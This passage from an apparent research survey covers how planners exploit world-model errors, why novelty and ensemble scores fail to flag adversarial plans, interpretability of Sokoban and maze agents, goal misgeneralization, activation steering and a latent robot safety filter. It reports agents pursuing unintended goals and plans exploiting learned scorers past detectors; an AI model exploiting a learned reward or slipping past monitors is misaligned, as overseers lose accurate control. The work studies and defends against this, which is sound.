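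To measure this, the researchers executed 50 candidates from a single round. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over, on average, to the true cost. At round 20, only 44% did. If true costs and errors vary independently, this share equals

(variance of true costs) / (variance of true costs + variance of errors)

so the true costs varied almost six times as much as the errors at round 10, and slightly less than the errors at round 20. Tian and colleagues expect the same problem wherever a system optimises against a learned model, including the reward models used to train language models.

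Pham and Bera point out in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) that a cost based only on distance to the goal does nothing to keep the search close to the training data. Limiting each action to the range found in the recordings lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. For LeWorldModel on Cube, the rate stayed at 16% because nearly all the actions were already within range. There, the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues instead propose adding new trajectories to the training data and training the model further on them, so that it is more familiar with the states that planning reaches.

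### Why the predictions give no warning

Tian and colleagues looked for a score that would distinguish adversarial plans from genuine ones. They took problems that CEM had solved in at least one round and compared the later plans that still worked with those that failed. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

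On Wall, the predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51, as expected, because the planner had selected every plan for its low predicted cost. The distance from the last predicted embedding to the nearest training example did no better, at 0.47. For all but one of the adversarial plans, the last predicted embedding was as close to the training data as a real frame is. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56, and scores based on the size of the planned actions reached at most 0.63.

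An inspector who decoded these predicted endings into images would therefore probably see a normal scene with the agent at its goal, but in one published example the agent actually ended up on the wrong side of the wall. The decoded MuZero search trees were more helpful because illegal board positions came out blurred.

Another common warning sign is disagreement between several predictors trained on the same task. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, which studies a world model for driving, this disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.52 for detecting obstacles that had faded from the model's predictions. It was more useful on Wall, where Tian and colleagues raised the success rate from 39% to 61% by training four more predictors and penalising plans on which the five disagreed.

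### Position labels that disagreed with the images

The researchers traced the Wall failures to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The predictor learned both rates, so it predicted half the true change in the agent's position for a given action. The adversarial plans exploited this error with actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out recordings looked normal, presumably because those recordings contained the same mistake.

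When the researchers used the simulator to correct the position labels and trained the model further, CEM's success rate rose to 82% and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. When they read the positions off the images instead, the rates were 85% and 3%. As a control, they gave the model the same extra training with the original labels. It succeeded on 42% of 50 test problems, compared with 84% for a model trained on corrected labels, so the gain came from correcting the labels.

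Much of the 52% adversarial rate therefore reflects one faulty dataset, but adversarial plans also appeared in other tasks. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Those seven include LeWorldModel on Cube and on Reacher. The researchers traced the cause only for Wall.

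### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' fix, the round-trip check, relies on a plan containing both actions and a predicted future. If the predicted future is realistic, it should be possible to infer roughly which actions produced it from its embeddings alone.

The check uses a small network g, which takes two successive embeddings and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. It learns from real recordings. During planning, the check applies g to the predicted embeddings of each candidate and compares the result with the planned actions. For a plan with H blocks, the mismatch is

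r = (1/H) · sum over the blocks of ‖g(z_t, z_{t+1}) − s_t‖²

where s_t is the sum of the actions planned for block t. CEM then minimises

predicted cost + β · (σ_c / σ_r) · r

where σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and of r among the candidates in that round. Dividing one by the other puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets how much the mismatch counts.

The check uses the sum of the actions in a block because two embeddings often can't determine the separate actions. An agent that moves right for the first two steps of a block and then waits ends up in the same place as one that waits first and moves right for the last two. In Two-Room, a network recovered the sum with an R² of 0.96, while one trained to recover the separate actions did no better than guessing their average. An earlier method called ACID compares separate actions, and using its target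 on Wall raised success to only 64%.

Suppose a genuine plan has a predicted cost of 0.5 and a mismatch of 0.1, while an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.2 and a mismatch of 0.6. Adding the mismatch with weight λ makes the costs 0.5 + 0.1λ and 0.2 + 0.6λ, so the genuine plan has the lower cost when λ is above 0.6. If both plans had the same mismatch, no value of λ would change their ranking.

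The table shows how often the final plan succeeded without replanning. JEPA-WM is a later model with the same image encoder as DINO-WM but a different predictor.

| Model, task and planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
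| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T, CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room, CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room, MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
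| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with an adversarial rate above 10%, and the gain was statistically significant in five. In the six combinations with lower rates, it did not significantly raise success, and success often fell. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems and leaving the planner unchanged if the rate is low. Measuring the rate requires a simulator or another setting where failed plans do no harm.

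On Wall, the check came close to the result with corrected labels, although it used no information about the error. It also did better than stopping the search early, since CEM's best round reached only 56%. But the check only makes bad plans less likely to be chosen and doesn't guarantee that any single plan is safe. Success fell from 76% to 65% when the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, so a longer search may also find plans that pass the check and still fail.

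### How replanning hid the fault

Most evaluations would not have revealed this problem because they let the agent replan. Zhou and colleagues' own results hint at it. On Wall, DINO-WM succeeded 74% of the time when it carried out a single plan to the end, compared with 96% when it could observe the result and replan.

The published evaluation for Wall also stops each search after ten rounds, just before CEM's plans start to get worse. Under these conditions, Tian and colleagues found that CEM's first plan solved 54% of the problems without the round-trip check and 66% with it. By the second plan, CEM had solved 88% without the check and 89% with it. A developer who looked only at the final success rates would miss the gap between the first plans, which matters if a failed first plan can break something or hurt someone, because replanning can't undo the damage. On Cube, the gap remained after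 replanning, with CEM reaching 70% without the check and 81% with it.

In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) separated the contributions of the score and the search. They executed every candidate in CEM's final round and compared the one with the best score to one drawn at random. For DINO-WM on Wall, after a small search of five rounds with 64 samples each, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 23% of episodes and a random one in 3%. After 30 rounds of 300 samples, the figures were 65% and 63%. The score had guided the longer search towards good plans, but it barely helped to choose among the final candidates. Wang and colleagues' ranking test on LeWorldModel gave a similar result.

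In Zhang and Li's study, a single DINO-WM plan succeeded 65% of the time after 30 rounds, well above Tian and colleagues' 39%. Zhang and Li used a different trained copy of DINO-WM, from the developers of JEPA-WM, and planned 30 steps ahead instead of 25. For JEPA-WM, the success rates in the two studies were close, at 74% and 71%. The sharp decline may therefore be specific to the original DINO-WM model. Zhang and Li compared only two search sizes, so we can't tell from their results whether success peaked at a size in between.

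Zhang and Li also tested how much of the problem came from the predictions. They measured how much farther from success the top-scored candidate ended than the best one available, on a scale where the best candidate is 0 and a random pick is 1. For DINO-WM on Wall after the small search, this gap was 0.50. It fell only to 0.42 when they computed the distances from the images actually observed instead of from the predictions. In PointMaze, the same change reduced the gap from 0.59 to 0.08. Most of the remaining error on Wall therefore came from the distance itself, and better predictions would not remove it.

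### Whether predicted transitions encode actions as real ones do

The round-trip check trains a network on real transitions and applies it to predicted ones. This works only if an action changes the embedding similarly in both. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix to test this condition.

They freeze the world model and take recorded transitions. For each one, they compute the embedding of the real next image and the embedding that the model predicts. They train one probe to recover the action from the real transitions and another to recover it from the predicted ones, then test each probe on both kinds. The matrix holds the four average squared errors:

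| | Tested on real transitions | Tested on predicted transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on real transitions | D_RR | D_RP |
| Probe trained on predicted transitions | D_PR | D_PP |

If D_PP is small and D_PR is large, the predictor has its own way of encoding actions. Suppose the encoder always sets one coordinate to zero, but the predictor copies the action into it. A probe trained on predictions can read the action from that coordinate perfectly, so D_PP is zero. On real transitions the coordinate is always zero, so the same probe fails. An inspector who tested only the predictions would wrongly conclude that the model represents the effects of actions well.

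Chen and colleagues produced this pattern deliberately by training versions of LeWorldModel with an extra loss that made actions easier to recover from either real or predicted transitions. On Cube, training on real transitions lowered D_RR from 0.37 to 0.16 and raised planning success from 74% to 84%. Training on predicted transitions lowered D_PP from 0.37 to 0.11 but left D_RR at 0.34, and success rose only to 78%. But in Two-Room, the version trained on predicted transitions planned best, with 94% success compared with 87% for the original, so a private encoding of actions does not always harm planning.

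Across the models the researchers trained for Cube, lower D_RR went with higher planning success. The rank correlation was 0.81 in magnitude, compared with 0.50 for ordinary prediction error. A score that combined D_RR with the gap between D_RR and D_RP correctly ordered 99% of the pairs of models whose success rates differed by more than five percentage points. The researchers had fitted the weight in this score on the same task. With that weight, the score correctly ordered 69% of all pairs of one LeWorldModel variant and one DINO-WM model.

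The matrix takes three to five seconds to compute once the embeddings are available, so developers can use it to screen many models. But the matrix averages over recorded actions, while the planner chooses unusual ones, so a model could do well on all four tests and still have a high adversarial rate. D_RR can also be large without any fault in the model, because some actions have the same effect and no probe could distinguish them.

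### Scoring a step the controller never reaches

A planner can also choose badly because it scores plans at the wrong moment. If it scores a plan only by the distance to the goal after the last step, but the controller replans before that step, the score describes a moment that the controller never reaches under that plan.

Suppose two plans have these predicted distances to the goal after each of five steps:

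| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Both plans have a final cost of zero, so the cost does not favour the direct one. If the controller carries out one step of the detour and replans, the next search can choose another detour, and the agent may never arrive. The direct plan has the lower cost if we score the distance after step 1 (3 versus 5) or the sum of the distances over all five steps (6 versus 16).

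*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) studies this mismatch in models like LeWorldModel. Performance on Push-T and Two-Room recovered when the planner scored the plan at the last step the controller would execute. On a broader set of standard tasks, performance substantially recovered when the planner added up costs along the plan. Anyone who evaluated the system by scoring only the last planned step would have blamed the world model for a fault in how the planner used it.

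Changing the scoring time did not solve every task. In a version of Two-Room with a distant door, the agent must first move away from its goal to reach it. The best embedding-based cost reached 26.5% success, even with a learned value added. A system that set intermediate waypoints and used a local controller to move between them reached 79% to 93%. Vesessook and Yang note that a simple method that retrieves the nearest recorded example also did well, so good planning on this task may depend little on the learned predictor.

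## Sokoban and maze agents, whose plans and goals were read from their activations

A model-free agent is a single network that turns observations into actions. The reward affects it only in training, by determining how the weights change. Unlike a planner that searches through a world model, the agent doesn't produce candidate plans with predicted futures and scores when it acts, so an inspector has no reward head to run, no rollout to decode and no rejected plan to compare with the chosen one. DreamerV3 also acts without planning, but it has a world model that an inspector can run separately.

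Many model-free agents have a second output, called the critic, which estimates value. Training uses this estimate to judge the policy's actions, but the agent doesn't use it to choose them. To find out what such an agent will do next or what its goal is, an inspector has to look inside the network.

### A memory with a place for every square

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the training reward as −0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and +10 for finishing the level.

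The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has three layers, each a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Taking the same one of these 32 numbers from every square gives a map of the board, called a channel. The network updates the numbers on a square mainly from those on the same square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, it makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. The memory carries over to the next move.

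DRC agents behave as if they plan. They do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which uses a world model and search. Taufeeque and colleagues also cite a 4.7% improvement in the solve rate when the network processes the first image ten times before moving. But many learned rules of thumb together might produce the same behaviour, so these results can't show whether the network contains a plan.

### Reading the plan and changing it

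Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The researchers guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of the answers to two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square?
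- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it?

Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later in the episode, so if a probe can recover them from the current activations, those activations contain information that predicts the agent's behaviour.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The smallest probe took as input only the 32 numbers at one square of one layer, and had just 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers. It did far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network apparently stores its plan for a square at that square.

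When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, they formed routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. In their examples, several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the arrows first follow a short route that is blocked, then switch to a longer one. The plans also improved with more computation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

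To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. To mark a square as "never", for example, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the square's 32 numbers. They built two kinds of level, each offering a short route and a long one. In one kind, the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other, for pushing a box to its target. Including rotations and reflections, there were 200 levels of each kind. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

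| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' success rates varied widely around their averages. For the agent's path in layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Even adding numbers with no particular meaning to the squares on the short path can evidently divert the agent. The box edits in layer 3 are better evidence, because random probes almost never worked there.

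Bush and colleagues also saved the agent after every million training steps. They found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well, which supports the same conclusion.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the plan in a different trained DRC, and also the weights that produce it. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and found they could read most of the plan from single channels, without a probe. For instance, if one of the "box right" channels has a high activation at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square.

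The researchers checked their labels by editing each group of channels to change the agent's next action and measuring how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| Channels | Number | What they represent | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes, by direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps, by direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Several directions together | not reported |
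| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The coming move | 98.9% |
| Next action, across the board | 4 | The coming move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets | not reported |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | not reported |

Edits based on earlier linear probes worked 82.5% of the time for box movement but only 20.7% for agent movement. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement channels scored lower than the others because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push a box.

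The network builds its plan as follows:

1. The encoder raises the path channels on squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Sets of weights called plan extension kernels lengthen these beginnings by about one square per update. If "box right" is high on a square, the forward kernel raises it on the next square to the right, where the push would leave the box. A backward kernel does the reverse, starting from the target.
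3. Other kernels start a turn into a new direction. Their weights are smaller, so a route usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along the route and erase it from the dead end.
5. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.
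6. The agent-movement channels copy the finished box route and add the steps needed to reach the box. The next-action channels pick out the coming move.

The kernel in step 2 encodes where a box ends up after a push. A world model's predictor f(z, a) encodes the same kind of fact, but this network learned it from reward alone, without being trained to predict anything about boxes.

The agent sometimes has to push two boxes across the same square in different directions. A separate set of long-term channels stores the later push and keeps it out of the competition in step 5. Once the agent has made the first push, the later one moves into the short-term channels.

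Two further experiments tested this account. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that the 59 path channels (the first three groups in the table) carried over from earlier steps, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. To test whether negative values erase dead ends, they forced the negative values at a wall to be positive in one large level, and the network drew its route straight through the wall. Over 512 levels, the same edit kept a dead-end route from fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values have other uses.

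The researchers also used the mechanism to fix a failure. On boards much larger than those used in training, the values fade before a route is complete. The original network solved a zigzag level only up to 15 × 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 × 25 without retraining. With a larger factor, the plans could become chaotic or get stuck in a loop.

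The agent may push one box part of the way, switch to another and then return to the first, which saves steps, but the account does not explain when or how it switches. It also does not explain why moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can change which plan the agent chooses. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points, which suggests that this DRC design regularly learns the same method.

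### A preference the reward did not specify

The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, so it favours short solutions, and the agent normally finds them. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the path channels that measures length. All routes grow at about the same speed, so a short one usually connects first and suppresses the others.

To separate the two explanations, they wrote two partial routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network completed the long route and dropped the short one. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one. The network therefore picks whichever route connects soonest and most strongly, which in ordinary levels is nearly always the shortest.

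Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They argue that its learned goal differs harmlessly from the training reward. "Goal" may be too strong a word, because the mismatch appeared only when the researchers wrote an unusual state into the agent's memory, and it could equally be called a shortcut in how the network searches. Under either description, someone who knew only the reward would have predicted the wrong route.

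### An open world without a map in the memory

The DRC's memory has a place for every square, so researchers knew where to look for each part of the plan. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose memory is a list of 512 numbers, with no place set aside for each square. The agent moves through ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 × 96 squares, and sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half.

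The agents explored each new landscape in widening loops, then returned to places where they had found food. A linear decoder could use the 512 numbers to estimate an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future better than chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that planning-like behaviour can emerge in complex environments without a world model.

The researchers trained these agents both to earn reward and to report their own position relative to the starting point. Without the second task, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large landscapes. That task directly trains the agents to store their current position, so it is unsurprising that a decoder can find it. Predicting an agent's future position is also weaker evidence of a plan than Bush and colleagues' edits, because the agent's location and direction of travel may be enough to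 predict roughly where it will be.

The study's analysis of behaviour may be more useful to an overseer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices about which food patch to revisit. The agents favoured patches where they had seen more prey and which they had visited more recently, and avoided those where they had met more predators. This model describes the agents' trade-offs without examining the network's internals, though only for situations like those in the data.

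### The mouse that went to the corner

In the Sokoban experiment, the learned preference diverged from the reward only under an artificial edit, but in a maze experiment, moving the target was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, drawn as a mouse, that was trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse skilfully navigated to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

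They call this failure goal misgeneralization, a term that the researcher Rohin Shah proposed. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal, and so earns little reward. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about also earns little reward, but that is a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues separate the two by comparing two explanations of a recorded path τ:

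p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of p(τ | R) · p(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over fixed rules d of p(τ | d) · p(d)

The agent explanation assumes that the path aims at some goal, while the device explanation assumes that it follows a fixed rule with no goal. If the reward is low and the path is more probable under the agent explanation, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, a path that ran to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which makes the agent explanation far more likely. For a wandering path, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

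They produced the failure in other games too. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run right, and usually ran past the coin when it was placed earlier in the level. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats this result in simpler mazes. It also points out that an agent moving at random usually bumps into one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is weak evidence that an agent was aiming for it.

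CoinRun also shows why the critic is a poor guide to an agent's goal. The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the critic gave the highest values to states where the agent stood at the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the policy had been maximizing the critic's values, the agent would have stopped at the wall. Instead, it kept running right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got there.

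### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for the goal inside one of Langosco's maze agents. During this agent's training, the cheese could be anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares, so the corner was a slightly less reliable guide to its location. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory of earlier steps.

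Mini and colleagues first looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it did not simply have the wrong goal. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the square where the paths split, were enough to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path. They conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different circumstances.

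About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels that are active where the cheese is. To test them, they replaced these channels' activations in one maze with those from a second maze. The agent's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. These channels therefore affect the agent's choice mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

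They then steered the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent would take each correct step towards the chosen square. Over all the squares in 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a probability of 0.7 per step, the agent has only a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without deviating. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find.

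A second method doesn't require knowing what individual channels do. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top right corner drew the agent towards that corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If a vector simply controlled how strongly the agent pursued a target, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects, so neither vector seems to work that way.

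The edits may change the agent's perception of the maze rather than its goals. A channel that activates at the cheese gives its position, so changing the channel is much like showing the agent a false picture. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Whether the agent chooses the cheese or the corner in a given maze must depend on how later layers use this information, which the researchers did not trace. An overseer could use such edits to redirect the agent but couldn't tell from these channels how strongly it prefers one destination to another.

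### Why the reward cannot settle which goal an agent learns

If the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training, a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching that corner have the same value at every step. Training uses only those values, so with the same random draws it would produce exactly the same network under either reward. No one could tell from the finished weights which reward the designers intended. The goal the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with that network and training method.

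Watching the trained agent in more mazes of the same kind doesn't reveal its goal either. Both goals lead to the same path in every training maze, so an observer who starts out thinking them equally likely should still think so after a million mazes. Suppose the observer then moves the cheese away from the corner. If an agent whose goal is the cheese turns towards it 95% of the time, and one whose goal is the corner does so 5% of the time, a single turn towards the corner raises the probability of the corner goal from 50% to 95%. A second raises it above 99%.

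This calculation can still mislead because it considers only two goals. Mini and colleagues' agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the distances. An observer who tested it in two mazes with distant cheese would be almost certain that its goal was the corner, and would predict its behavior incorrectly in most mazes.

The most direct remedy is to train the agent in situations where the intended goal and its proxy call for different actions. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level pursued coins anywhere in it. But a little variety is not always enough. The maze agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

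*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that favors mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. If the cheese is outside the corner in one maze in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training on average reward does little to correct it. But the agent's regret in that one maze may be the maximum possible, so methods that select for high regret will keep training on it. In grid worlds, including a remake of the cheese maze, these methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on random mazes did. They still depend on someone allowing mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

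Designers can also choose a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to cross a grid with lava in it. The lava and the goal were always in the same places. The tree solved the task, but its rules suited only that layout and were not general rules for avoiding lava and reaching the goal. Anyone could see this by reading the tree, without testing it in a new situation or intervening on it. After the researchers varied the layout, they got a tree that solved the new layouts and was still readable. A tree of this size can't process camera images as the maze network does, so this option is limited to tasks with simple inputs.

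### What would carry over to larger systems

The most detailed results come from networks whose activations are laid out as a map of their world. In the DRC and the maze network, a number's position in the grid shows which part of the board it concerns, so a researcher only has to work out what kind of thing it represents. LeWorldModel's 192 numbers and ForageWorld's 512 are not arranged this way, and in ForageWorld the researchers could decode the agent's position only after training the agent to output it.

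The DRC also applies its nonlinear functions to each channel separately, so the rest of the network can't compensate for an arbitrary mixing of the channels. This may be why single channels were so readable.

Bush and colleagues also had to guess the right questions. In Sokoban, two questions with five possible answers describe nearly everything that a plan could contain. Nobody has such a list for a household robot, and a probe can't find a kind of plan that nobody thought to test for. To train the probes, the researchers also needed correct answers, which they got from complete records of thousands of episodes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider similarly relied on a simulator's true state. People can label 96 or 128 channels by eye, but even then a fifth of the DRC's channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues automated part of the labelling for their four additional networks, but the automatic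 labels matched the manual ones only moderately well (an F1 score of 74% for the box and agent channels).

Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment can learn to plan.

Methods that compare two situations should carry over more easily. Mini and colleagues' pasting test and their cheese vector need only a pair of inputs that differ in one respect, and in principle neither requires the activations to form a map. A developer could record a robot's activations with and without a person in the room and test whether swapping them changes its route. But someone has to choose the pair, and Mini and colleagues knew to compare the cheese with the corner because Langosco and colleagues had already seen the mouse run to an empty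 corner. For a new system, an overseer would have to think of the unintended goal before it caused a failure.

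## A robot safety filter and a plan translator that work on latent states

The Sokoban and maze researchers tried to find out what an agent had already learned to pursue. Other researchers start from a goal or constraint that people can state, such as "go to the red key" or "don't spill the bag", and train a network to recognise it in the latent state. A system can then use that network's output to block or reward an action. This method doesn't require anyone to know what any single coordinate stands for, but it depends on the new network's output being accurate.

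### A value for the worst moment ahead

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter for robots. A safety filter checks each action that a task policy or human operator proposes and replaces it if it would lead to danger.

People first label recorded images as failures or non-failures. A small classifier, ℓ(z), learns to give a negative number to the embeddings of failures and a positive number to the rest. This isn't enough to prevent failures, because a robot that has yanked up the closed end of an open bag may be unable to stop the contents from falling out, even though nothing has fallen yet. The researchers therefore train a second network, the safety value:

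V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))}

V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. Control engineers call this calculation reachability analysis, and it normally requires equations for how the machine moves. Nakamura and colleagues replace those equations with the world model's predictor f and learn V by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts, with a discount factor that makes the learning converge.

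Suppose a state has ℓ = 0.2, and every action from it leads to a spill with ℓ = −1, the lowest possible value. Then V = min{0.2, −1} = −1, so a spill is already unavoidable even though the classifier rates the state as safe. One step earlier, ℓ is 0.8 and the robot can either keep pulling, which leads to the state with V = −1, or lower the bag, which leads to a state with V = 0.6. The value of this earlier state is min{0.8, 0.6} = 0.6, so the robot can still avoid a spill if the filter blocks the pull.

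To check an action, the filter predicts the next embedding and computes its V. If V is at or below a threshold, the robot instead takes an action from a safety policy trained to maximize V.

PlaNet adds up rewards, so a large reward later can make up for a bad moment. This can't happen after a spill with V, which depends only on the worst moment. But V also assumes the robot will take the best available action, so overrating a single action can hide a danger. If the predictor wrongly maps one action from the lost state to a state with V = 0.5, the lost state's value rises from −1 to 0.2. A filter with a threshold of zero would then allow the pull. The threshold of 0.3 that Nakamura and colleagues used on their robot would still block it, but a large enough error would raise the value above 0.3 too.

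Changing the objective also takes more work than replacing PlaNet's reward head. For a new kind of failure, people have to label images, train a new classifier and learn V again.

### Falling blocks and spilled sweets

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a simple rule about keeping its distance would not have worked. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but ℓ did not turn negative until step 28, when they had fallen.

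The task policy in this experiment was a DreamerV3 agent whose reward already included a penalty for toppling blocks. It still toppled one in 36% of 50 trials. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the agent's success rate from 64% to 80%. Another filter, which estimates the probability of failure, had a failure rate of 28% at one threshold. At half that threshold the rate was 22%, but the arm did not finish the task in 70% of trials.

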